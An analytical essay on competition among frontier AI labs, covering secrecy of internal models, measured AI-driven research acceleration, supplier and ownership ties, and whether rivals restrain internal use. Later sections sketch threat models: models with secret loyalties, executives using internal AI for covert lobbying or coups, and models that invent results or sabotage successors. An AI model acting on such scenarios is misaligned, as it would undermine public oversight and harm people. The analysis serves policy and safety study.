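Followers can't distill a model that a lab keeps internal. They can still hire the lab's staff, listen to rumours and do their own research, but these are slower and less reliable ways to catch up.

OpenAI's o1 is the closest thing to an experiment on whether keeping a model secret slows competitors. None of them released a similar model while o1 was secret, but DeepSeek did soon after o1 went on sale, even though OpenAI hid its full reasoning from customers. DeepSeek may have been close already, so this one case can't show how much the release helped. But competitors would at least have learned from the release that the approach worked.

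The leading labs depend much less on seeing each other's models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 too soon after the Mythos announcement to have learned much from it, and the two companies' internal models independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. So secrecy would probably hurt the followers in Goldstein and Salib's argument more than it would hurt another frontier lab.

Anthropic evidently believes its competitors could learn even from a description of its research. It let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its work, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has commercial reasons to call its secrets valuable, but it also had reasons to let METR publish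 a more convincing report.

If rivals lack access to the leader's work, falling training costs could favour the leader. Suppose that Alder's research on efficient training becomes four times as fast while Birch's continues at the old pace. The computing power Alder needs to reach a given standard then halves every two months, while Birch's halves every eight. After a year, Alder needs 1/64 of the original amount and Birch a little over a third, so Birch needs about 23 times as much computing power as Alder to build the same model.

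### How large is the speed-up now?

The best evidence about the speed-up comes from one company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

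The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. The drop could mean the rest of the industry has accelerated less than Anthropic, as we would expect if one lab were starting to pull ahead of the others. It could also reflect which models happened to be in the comparison.

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal models rule this out. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold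 for automated research, which the public did not learn until November.

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

- Better models come from larger training runs as well as better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
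- Better methods need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of that, or about four to nine.
- The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace for several months takes still more, perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which fits surprisingly well. But such reports can mislead because, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out before METR's assessment, people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

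The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward mainly because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed.

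The November update now gives a unanimous forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. It defines this roughly as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Its simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among runs of its full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

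The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extrapolate from the same few months at Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the forecasts would be too early. The authors also published quickly and acknowledged possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more chips for experiments, and those chips would have produced some of the gains. Tadepalli calculates that this reduces AI's share from 80% to less than half. Counted multiplicatively, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and half of a doubling is about 1.4 times. The objection is reasonable, but Tadepalli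 infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and doesn't measure them.

If research moves at twice its ordinary speed, the eight-week median lead among recently released models amounts to less than four months of ordinary progress. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google. If their research has accelerated as much as Anthropic's, the labs could all speed up and still stay close together.

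### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. The most extreme version is a software-only singularity, in which the cycle continues without more chips. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, built a toy model of this scenario. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity happens.

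The results of models of this kind depend heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the quality of a lab's software *r* times. If AI does all the research, and the amount of research grows in proportion to software quality, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

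Suppose *r* is 2 and Alder's first doubling takes three months. Each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. Birch follows the same path three months behind. When Alder completes its first doubling, its software is twice as good as Birch's. Six months later, Alder's is 68 times as good as at the start and Birch's is about 6 times as good, so Alder's advantage has grown to nearly twelvefold, though Birch is still three months behind. The same formula implies that Alder's software would become infinitely good shortly after the tenth month, so it must fail before then.

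The formula also leaves out experiments. If researchers and computing power contribute equally, and the lab can't get more chips, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At exactly 2, Alder's software would double every three months indefinitely, and its advantage over Birch would stay twofold.

Some doubt that faster researchers can get around a shortage of chips. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers who can prepare an experiment in hours instead of days still have to wait for cluster time, power and clean data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further by modelling algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in computing power. Their assumptions rule out a software-only singularity, and they fitted the model to the steady growth of 2019 to 2025, before most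 of the acceleration that METR measured.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that a chip shortage will soon stop it. However, outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### When rivals keep up and when one escapes

Alder's lead stays steady only if Birch gets the same speed-up once it has an equally good model, and with fewer chips it might not. Suppose that a level-3 model makes Birch's research only twice as fast. When Birch gets that model, Alder is 12 months of ordinary progress ahead, and Birch would need six months to cover that distance. Three months later the gap is 18 months of ordinary progress, and Birch would need nine months. The lead time grows for as long as the difference in speed lasts, so whether rivals keep up could depend on their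 access to chips.

A small early lead could also produce the difference in speed if Alder uses its model to earn more than Birch and spends the profit on chips. This gives Alder a reason to sell the model or products built with it, so the lab most likely to escape may be one that sells something very profitable while keeping its best research model to itself.

A limit on progress would help Birch. If both labs have the same chips and progress stops at level 27, Alder gets there in month 6 and Birch in month 9. Alder's exclusive advantage then lasts three months, however large it was at its peak. Diminishing returns that only slow progress would narrow the gap more gradually.

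Leaks would also help rivals catch up. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US lab trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. A thief could skip years of research in a day, but would still need enough chips to use what it stole.

Several rivals are therefore likely to remain if they have similar numbers of chips, get similar speed-ups from their own models, and face diminishing returns before the leader can turn its advantage into more chips. One lab could gain a lasting advantage if its progress compounds and its rivals have fewer chips or can't learn its methods. A constant lead of three months could also be enough if it gave the lab time to do something its rivals couldn't undo.

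Two or three labs could also pull ahead of the rest together. If everyone's research ran at four times the old speed and an open-weight developer stayed six months behind, it would trail the leaders by two years of progress at the old speed. The market would still pass the sole-holder test, but customers would have a much weaker alternative if the leading labs all stopped selling their best models.

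## What changes because labs share suppliers and investors?

Whether rivals can keep up with a leading lab depends partly on how many chips they can get, and the frontier labs buy them from a few companies. Some of these suppliers own shares in two competing labs. Google and SpaceX supply Anthropic while building models that compete with Claude. Such ties could weaken competition between labs, but the companies involved also fund much of it.

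### Who supplies and owns the labs

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier labs use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent cloud computing capacity to the labs, and two of them also design their own chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. Anthropic uses all three kinds of chip, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The table shows the main links in late 2026.

| Company | What it supplies | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic |
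|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips, mostly through clouds | Holds shares | Holds shares |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity to both labs | About 27%, perhaps less since February 2026 | Holds shares |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity and Trainium chips to both labs | About 5% | 14.7% (projected) |
| Google | Cloud capacity and TPU chips to Anthropic | None known | 13.7% (projected) |
| SpaceX | Nvidia-based capacity to Anthropic | None known | None known |

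The projected stakes for Amazon and Google in Anthropic assume that Anthropic completes its share sale on the terms in its prospectus (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The 27% figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) and probably predates OpenAI's latest funding round. In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026).

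Much of this money returns to the suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The suppliers also help Anthropic pay. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google could provide up to $20 billion of further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion, both subject to conditions. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

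The US Federal Trade Commission described an earlier version of this pattern in a January 2025 staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Both labs have since added suppliers. Citing the *Financial Times*, Zhang (2026) reported in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn that Microsoft's nearly exclusive hold on OpenAI's cloud business ended in April 2026. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

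### The squeeze on the labs

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most of the profit from AI will not go to the labs. A company that uses a model through an API can move to another lab by changing a setting and keep its data. If the labs raised prices together, many customers would settle for a weaker model. In May 2026, when they wrote, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

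Labs have far less choice when they buy. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and with the three main memory makers. A newcomer would need years to get similar contracts. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2025 and projected 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027.

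There is good evidence both that AI developers compete and that their suppliers are concentrated. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, quality-adjusted AI prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over about three years, the number of developers offering the best available model at some price rose from two to eight. The brief also puts Nvidia's share of the graphics chip market at 90% and the three largest cloud providers' share of the cloud market at 74%, though both figures are from 2023. Nvidia has since strengthened its position by ordering ahead from its own suppliers. Its commitments to them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, and its gross margin was about 75%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

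But the labs are doing better than the argument implies. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing power and infrastructure. A year later, Zinner reports, it spent 55% of its revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. That share might rise again when Anthropic has to renew those contracts at higher prices. Amazon's and Google's chips also give labs an alternative to Nvidia, although TSMC makes all three companies' chips.

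The pressure on prices could also ease if Chinese open models fall further behind, because customers would lose more by switching to them. A commenter on the essay, who had co-written a proposal for a publicly funded European AI lab, cited a US government evaluation as evidence that this is happening.

Low prices for model access make a lab more willing to keep its best model to itself. Expensive chips alone don't favour either keeping the model or selling access to it, because a chip costs the same whether it serves customers or does research. Whether the lab can buy more chips at all matters more.

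### When a shortage looks like hoarding

Garicano and Saa-Requejo find it puzzling that TSMC and Nvidia ration their products instead of charging whatever buyers would pay. They think the companies do this so that AI use grows now and earns them more later. As a result, a lab may be unable to get more chips even if it would pay twice the contract price.

If a lab could always buy more chips, it would serve any customer who paid more than the extra chips cost, however valuable its own research was. When suppliers ration chips, the lab has to take them from research to serve another customer, so it may turn away customers it could serve at a profit. It would serve them if it had more chips, though outsiders may mistake its refusal for hoarding.

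Anthropic has been in a similar position. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* described the company rushing to secure capacity after underestimating demand for its coding and office products. Extra supply can help distinguish a shortage from hoarding. If a lab's capacity grows much faster than demand and its best model remains unavailable, a shortage was probably not the main reason.

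The N3 projections suggest that the shortage could last. The supply of AI chips can grow quickly while they take factory capacity from phones and computers, but little is left to take once AI chips use 90% of N3 output. Their supply on N3 can then grow only about as fast as TSMC expands production, unless designers get more from each wafer or move to another process. In the game between Alder and Birch, two labs with enough chips for both customers and internal work released their models, however valuable internal use was. More factories might therefore do more to get models released than another frontier lab competing for the same chips.

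### What the clouds want

Cloud providers have a strong interest in having models to sell. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made about 44% of its revenue, nearly $15 billion, through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The providers kept a fee and passed on the rest. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Prior (2026) notes in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that it brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue.

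A lab that closed its API would therefore upset its largest distributors. Google could respond by withholding money, because part of the financing it promised Anthropic depends on Anthropic meeting targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has usually exceeded those targets. It could probably meet them while holding back one model, but not if it stopped selling access altogether.

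A cloud provider's other income gives it less reason to care whether a lab hoards its best model. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion even if it uses every Trainium chip for internal research. A provider that also owns shares in the lab may gain if exclusive use of the model makes the lab more valuable. Cloud providers might also get the model when the public can't, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google did with Mythos Preview. The OECD brief warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large companies in cloud computing, operating systems and cybersecurity. These companies would probably object if a lab kept its best model entirely to itself, but they might accept being the only outsiders with access.

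### What a shared supplier can do

A supplier can decide which lab gets scarce chips first. In November, Nvidia was shipping its newest system to five clouds, including those of Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so it wasn't reserving the system for one of them, though this doesn't show how many each received. A company that sells to every lab has good reason to keep several of them healthy, since a single surviving customer could bargain for lower prices. Nvidia's preferences therefore probably help the market pass the sole-holder test. They help much less with the release test, because Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether a lab uses it internally or to serve customers.

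Suppliers that compete with their customers have more reason to favour some labs over others. SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice once its initial terms expire in January and March 2027. If SpaceXAI did so, Anthropic would have very little time to replace capacity that it expects to cost $3.1 billion a month.

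This gives SpaceX an unusually strong threat. In the repeated game, Birch could punish Alder for breaking ranks only by releasing its own model. A rival that supplied Alder's chips could also take those away. But carrying out the threat would hurt SpaceX too. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX equaled 63% of SpaceX's revenue, compared with only about 4% for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google could therefore more easily do without Anthropic's business, but it is bound by a firmer contract and would lose money on its shares in Anthropic if it damaged the company.

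Trouble at a shared supplier could slow every lab at once. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, asks whether Nvidia is financing demand for its own chips. Nvidia made these investments in the nine months to 25 October and hasn't disclosed how much went to each lab. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, warned that in a downturn Nvidia would lose chip sales while its investments fell in value. If it then stopped investing, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a source of money at the same time. Google could continue more easily because it has its own chips, cloud and advertising profits, and the group of frontier labs might shrink.

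Suppliers may also carry information between rivals. Before publishing its contracts, Anthropic blacked out its chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's financing and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's. This hides the terms from outside competitors, but Google also competes with Anthropic and knows the terms of the contract it signed. Anthropic's prospectus said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The Federal Trade Commission's staff had already warned in 2025 that such partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the labs.

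A cloud provider could infer a lot about a lab from ordinary business records. A very large block of chips running continuously for three months is probably training a model. If customer requests to the lab don't increase afterwards, the lab may have a finished model that it isn't selling. Sharing this information would help rivals discover a hidden lead and respond to it, but it would also help labs check that all of them were holding back their best models. Contracts and internal rules presumably limit such sharing, and no supplier is publicly known to have done it.

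A government can influence many labs through one supplier. The United States restricts Nvidia's exports, and Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the current quarter. Washington can slow a Chinese lab this way without having any authority over it. As a side effect, the restrictions protect the leading American labs from the outsiders most likely to stop them from jointly withholding their models. A government that wanted to prevent such withholding could also act through suppliers, for example by requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs so that officials would know when to ask a lab what it had built.

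### How common ownership could soften competition

In most economic theory, a company tries to maximise its own profit. The theory of common ownership starts from the observation that many shareholders also own part of a competitor, so they lose on one investment when the other takes its customers. If managers serve these shareholders, Alder will maximise

Alder's profit + λ × Birch's profit,

where λ is the weight its managers put on Birch. It is 0 if Alder's influential shareholders own none of Birch and 1 if they all own equal shares of both labs. For a single investor who completely controls Alder, λ is the investor's percentage of Birch divided by its percentage of Alder. An investor with 10% of Alder and 3% of Birch would choose a λ of 0.3.

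The table applies this to the original two-lab game, in which *k* is the value of using a new model internally. Both labs are assumed to have the same λ.

| Weight on the other lab's profit (λ) | Both release if *k* is | Both keep if *k* is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 3 | above 6 |
| 0.1 | below 2.2 | above 5.5 |
| 0.3 | below 0.6 | above 4.5 |
| 1 | never | above 1 |

When *k* is 2, both labs release if λ is 0.1, only one does if λ is 0.3, and neither does if λ is 1. Moderate common ownership therefore discourages the second release more than the first. Customers can still buy the capability, but from one seller at a higher price. λ would have to be above 0.8 to keep the capability off the market entirely at that value of *k*.

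In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested the theory on US airlines, several of which had the same few fund managers among their largest shareholders. They compared changes in fares on each route with changes in common ownership among the airlines flying it, and estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which combined two large shareholders for reasons that had little to do with air travel, and again found that fares rose with common ownership.

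Critics object that the measure combines ownership with each airline's share of passengers on a route, a share that can change together with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. If a weak competitor cut its flights, for instance, fares and the remaining airlines' shares would both rise. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone traced the correlation to market shares rather than ownership. They also found that the results were sensitive to assumptions about who controls an airline during bankruptcy.

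Economists still disagree about the airline result, and its supporters have to explain how a fund manager with a few per cent of an airline influences fares on one route. One proposed explanation is that such investors approve pay schemes that give airline executives less reason to beat their rivals. Even if the original estimate is right, it would be a poor guide to hoarding, because a lab that raised prices by 5% would still be selling its model.

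### Do the stakes carry enough influence?

The investors in AI labs hold larger percentage stakes than most fund managers hold in an airline, but they have less formal power. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders is due to hold 50.1% of the voting power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, although Pritchard lists its stake as slightly smaller than Microsoft's. An investor can still withhold money or chips, but it would be hard for Amazon to make either lab delay a release that the lab's management wanted.

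Even if Amazon could influence both labs' release decisions, its unequal stakes would give it a reason to favour Anthropic. Suppose that *k* is 2 and neither lab has released. If Anthropic releases alone, it gains 4 and OpenAI loses 5. Amazon, which owns 14.7% of Anthropic and 5% of OpenAI, gains about 0.34. If OpenAI releases alone, Amazon loses about 0.54. Amazon would therefore want only Anthropic to release, but it would lose if OpenAI responded by releasing too.

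Google's stake in Anthropic could matter even if it gives Google no influence over Anthropic, because Google decides when to release its own models. For every dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Anthropic, Google loses about 14 cents on its shares. In the same game, Google without the stake would get 3 by releasing its model after Anthropic and 2 by keeping it. With its share of Anthropic's profit included, Google would get 3.41 by releasing and 3.51 by keeping the model. These payoffs are invented, and Google probably cares more about defending its cloud and search businesses than about the shares. Still, a stake could weaken competition more directly this way than through a non-voting shareholder's influence over a lab's management.

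The opposing argument is that companies make these investments to avoid depending on one lab. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes them as hedges on the investors' own AI work and as responses to rivals' deals. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) shows why Microsoft would want a hedge. Amazon wants both OpenAI and Anthropic to use its Trainium chips, and wants to offer both labs' models to its cloud customers. It would gain little from offering both if the two labs stopped competing.

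Venture capital firms have similarly spread their money across labs. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, tmychow lists OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence among the investments of both Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. An investor might do this because it expects several labs to prosper together, or because it doesn't know which one will win. tmychow favours the second explanation and criticises the investors for it.

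Amazon's behaviour in 2026 supports the hedging explanation. Of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI, $35 billion was due only if the lab listed its shares or made a major AI breakthrough. Neither had happened by August, but Zhang reports that Amazon paid anyway, after OpenAI was allowed to use Amazon's cloud. By then Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic, an investment it valued at $238.7 billion at the end of September. An investor that mainly wanted to protect Anthropic from competition would hardly have given Anthropic's strongest rival another $35 billion to train models.

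The balance could change once both labs' shares trade publicly. Index funds will then own parts of both labs, as well as of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, and their stakes will be spread more evenly than Amazon's are now, which would make the ownership pattern more like that of airlines. But unlike airline shareholders, public investors in Anthropic could not outvote the founders on ordinary matters unless the founders gave up their voting majority.

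## If the best models stay internal, do rivals still limit how they are used?

If neither customers nor shareholders can make a lab release its best model, outsiders depend on whatever limits the lab's own use of it. The restraint test is whether rivals provide that limit. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have equally good models and neither sells access. The public can't use either model, but people may still be safer than if Alder alone had one, because Birch can hinder Alder.

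### The case for a balance of power

The fullest version of this argument is in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers the related question of whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as people at most mental work. Its best guess is that they shouldn't, because a single project would hold too much power. Several projects would divide that power among independent organisations, and more people would have both the expertise to recognise misconduct at a competitor and a reason to expose it.

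One kind of misconduct is giving a model a secret loyalty. Alder's chief executive might have a few engineers train a model that appears to work for the company but covertly serves the chief executive. Forethought thinks a single project could hide this more easily, since fewer independent experts could notice it.

A second lab also gives employees and governments an alternative. An engineer who objects to what Alder is doing can move to Birch without leaving the field, and Birch's managers would understand the significance of what the engineer told them. Stix and colleagues worry that governments will come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations, which would gradually shift political power to the company that controls it. A government that can go to Birch when it dislikes Alder's terms depends less on either company.

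In cybersecurity, Birch may protect outsiders without trying to. If its model finds a flaw in the web browser its staff use, the simplest way to protect them is to tell the browser's maker, which then fixes the flaw for everyone. Alder can then no longer use it against a hospital. But Birch could also keep the flaw secret and shield only its own computers, particularly if it might want to use the flaw itself.

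Forethought compared one project with several that sell their products, and part of its argument depends on those sales. Competing labs have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner and to more people, which leaves the rest of the world less powerless relative to them. That benefit disappears if all the labs keep their best models internal. A secret loyalty is also less likely to be exposed, because Birch can buy access to a model that Alder sells and test it, but can't test one that Alder keeps internal.

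Rivalry then protects only against domination by one lab. That protection is worth having, but the essay claims much more for competition, albeit with great uncertainty.

### A trading advantage and a political one

Suppose Alder uses its internal model to work out that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. If only Alder knows, it can buy slowly and pay little more than $100. If Birch works out the same thing with its own model, each lab has to buy before the other does, and their orders push the price towards $110. Birch erodes Alder's advantage by pursuing the same profit, even if it doesn't know what Alder is doing or care about other investors. This protects those investors only partly, because the ones who sell early still lose money, and Birch might be using its model only for research.

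Now suppose Alder uses its model to defeat a bill that would make labs disclose their internal models. Alder uses the model to work out which arguments would sway each undecided legislator, then passes them to friendly campaign groups. This doesn't move any prices, so Birch may never find out. If it does, it has little reason to object, because the bill would apply to Birch too. Both labs might also welcome restrictions on open-weight models, since the restrictions would keep newcomers out.

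Birch would be more likely to fight back if Alder were seeking a government contract that both labs wanted, but it might respond with its own covert campaign. That would make it harder for Alder to win, but legislators would know no more about who was trying to influence them. Rivalry protects outsiders best when the labs want something that only one of them can have, and when the contest leaves outsiders better off.

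The most extreme political use is a coup. Stix and colleagues, drawing on Forethought's later work on AI-enabled coups, imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's newest system. They might hack automated military systems or exploit ones with hidden loyalties, develop weapons in secret, or paralyse a country's defences before anyone could organise resistance.

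Birch would have good reason to oppose a coup by Alder, since a government installed by Alder probably wouldn't leave it alone. But an equally good model would be of little use to Birch if Alder acted first and nobody could reverse the result. To help stop the coup, Birch's model would already have to be protecting the country's military systems. This is a good reason for governments to have more than one lab test and defend such systems in advance, even if the labs don't sell their models to the public. This precaution wouldn't help if the leaders of both Alder and Birch joined the coup.

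### Does competition itself keep models internal?

Stix and colleagues argue that competition may push labs towards keeping their best models to themselves. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers. A lab that could use those models to expand from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions would progress much faster, and the income from selling access might look small by comparison.

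The labs may also expect that whichever of them reaches AGI first will win nearly the whole market. If so, selling a strong model before then would mainly help competitors keep up, and a lab would do better to wait until it had a "champion". It would also have reason to hide its progress so that competitors didn't speed up in response.

When they wrote this in April 2025, they acknowledged having little evidence that labs were behaving this way. OpenAI had finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, more than a year before making it public, but the company attributed the delay to caution. A better example was Safe Superintelligence, a lab that plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it has no existing customers to lose. The argument about incentives is plausible, but the largest labs haven't yet stopped selling.

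If every lab is racing for a prize that only one can win, each is trying to end the balance of power that protects outsiders. A lab that pulled ahead through better software might not need the new data centres that would normally alert competitors and officials.

### The cost of close competition

Rivalry can also put a careful lab at a disadvantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

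If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

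*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least *e*.

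The table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* set at 2.

| What each lab knows | Chance of disaster with two labs, *e* = 1 | Five labs, *e* = 1 | Two labs, *e* = 0.5 | Five labs, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every lab's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real labs, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model still shows a real tradeoff, because when Birch is close behind Alder, Alder can't dominate everyone else, and it also can't take many precautions without risking its lead.

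In the model, labs can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities than when they have to guess, so making them show competitors the test results for their internal AI systems might increase the danger. But at low enmity and low *μ*, labs that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than labs that know only their own. When each lab knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, adding labs can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak lab that took large risks.

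The theoretical model covers precautions that slow a lab down, and withholding an AI model from customers doesn't necessarily do that. If Alder withholds a dangerous model but still uses it for research, it stays in the race despite losing income. If it also stops its own researchers from using the model, it falls behind. Close competition therefore discourages pausing internal use more than it discourages withholding the model from customers, although pausing is more useful when the danger is that the model might sabotage its successor.

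### Why a lab might hold back anyway

A lab in the race model still has some reason to be careful, because a disaster hurts the winner too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that labs could lower enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Labs that cared less about which of them won would give up less by slowing down. But such agreements could also help labs hoard their models jointly, so they might reduce everyone else's access as well as the risk of disaster.

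In the model, precautions always slow a lab down, but in practice some don't. An AI system that invents results or ignores its instructions is a poor research assistant, so a lab may work faster if it fixes the system before using it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competition.

Forethought also describes a race to the top, in which labs compete to look responsible. They publish safety research, look for faults in each other's systems and build safer products if customers want them. But customers can't judge the safety of a model they never use, so they can't reward labs for it. Stix and colleagues therefore expect labs to have weaker incentives to make internal models safe. The race to the top might still affect what a lab publishes about its methods, but it would be a weak check on a model the lab doesn't disclose.

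### Limits that don't depend on rivals

Even a lab with no rivals would need other people's cooperation for much of what it wanted to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the speed at which capabilities improve. They take AI's potential seriously, including the possibility that it will automate AI research. Their view builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that classed AI with electricity and the internet as a transformative but "normal" technology.

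In the main example, medicine, an unreleased model might design a promising drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years. The lab would need hospitals, patients and a regulator, all of whom could ask questions or refuse. These constraints would restrain a monopolist almost as much as they would restrain one of five competitors.

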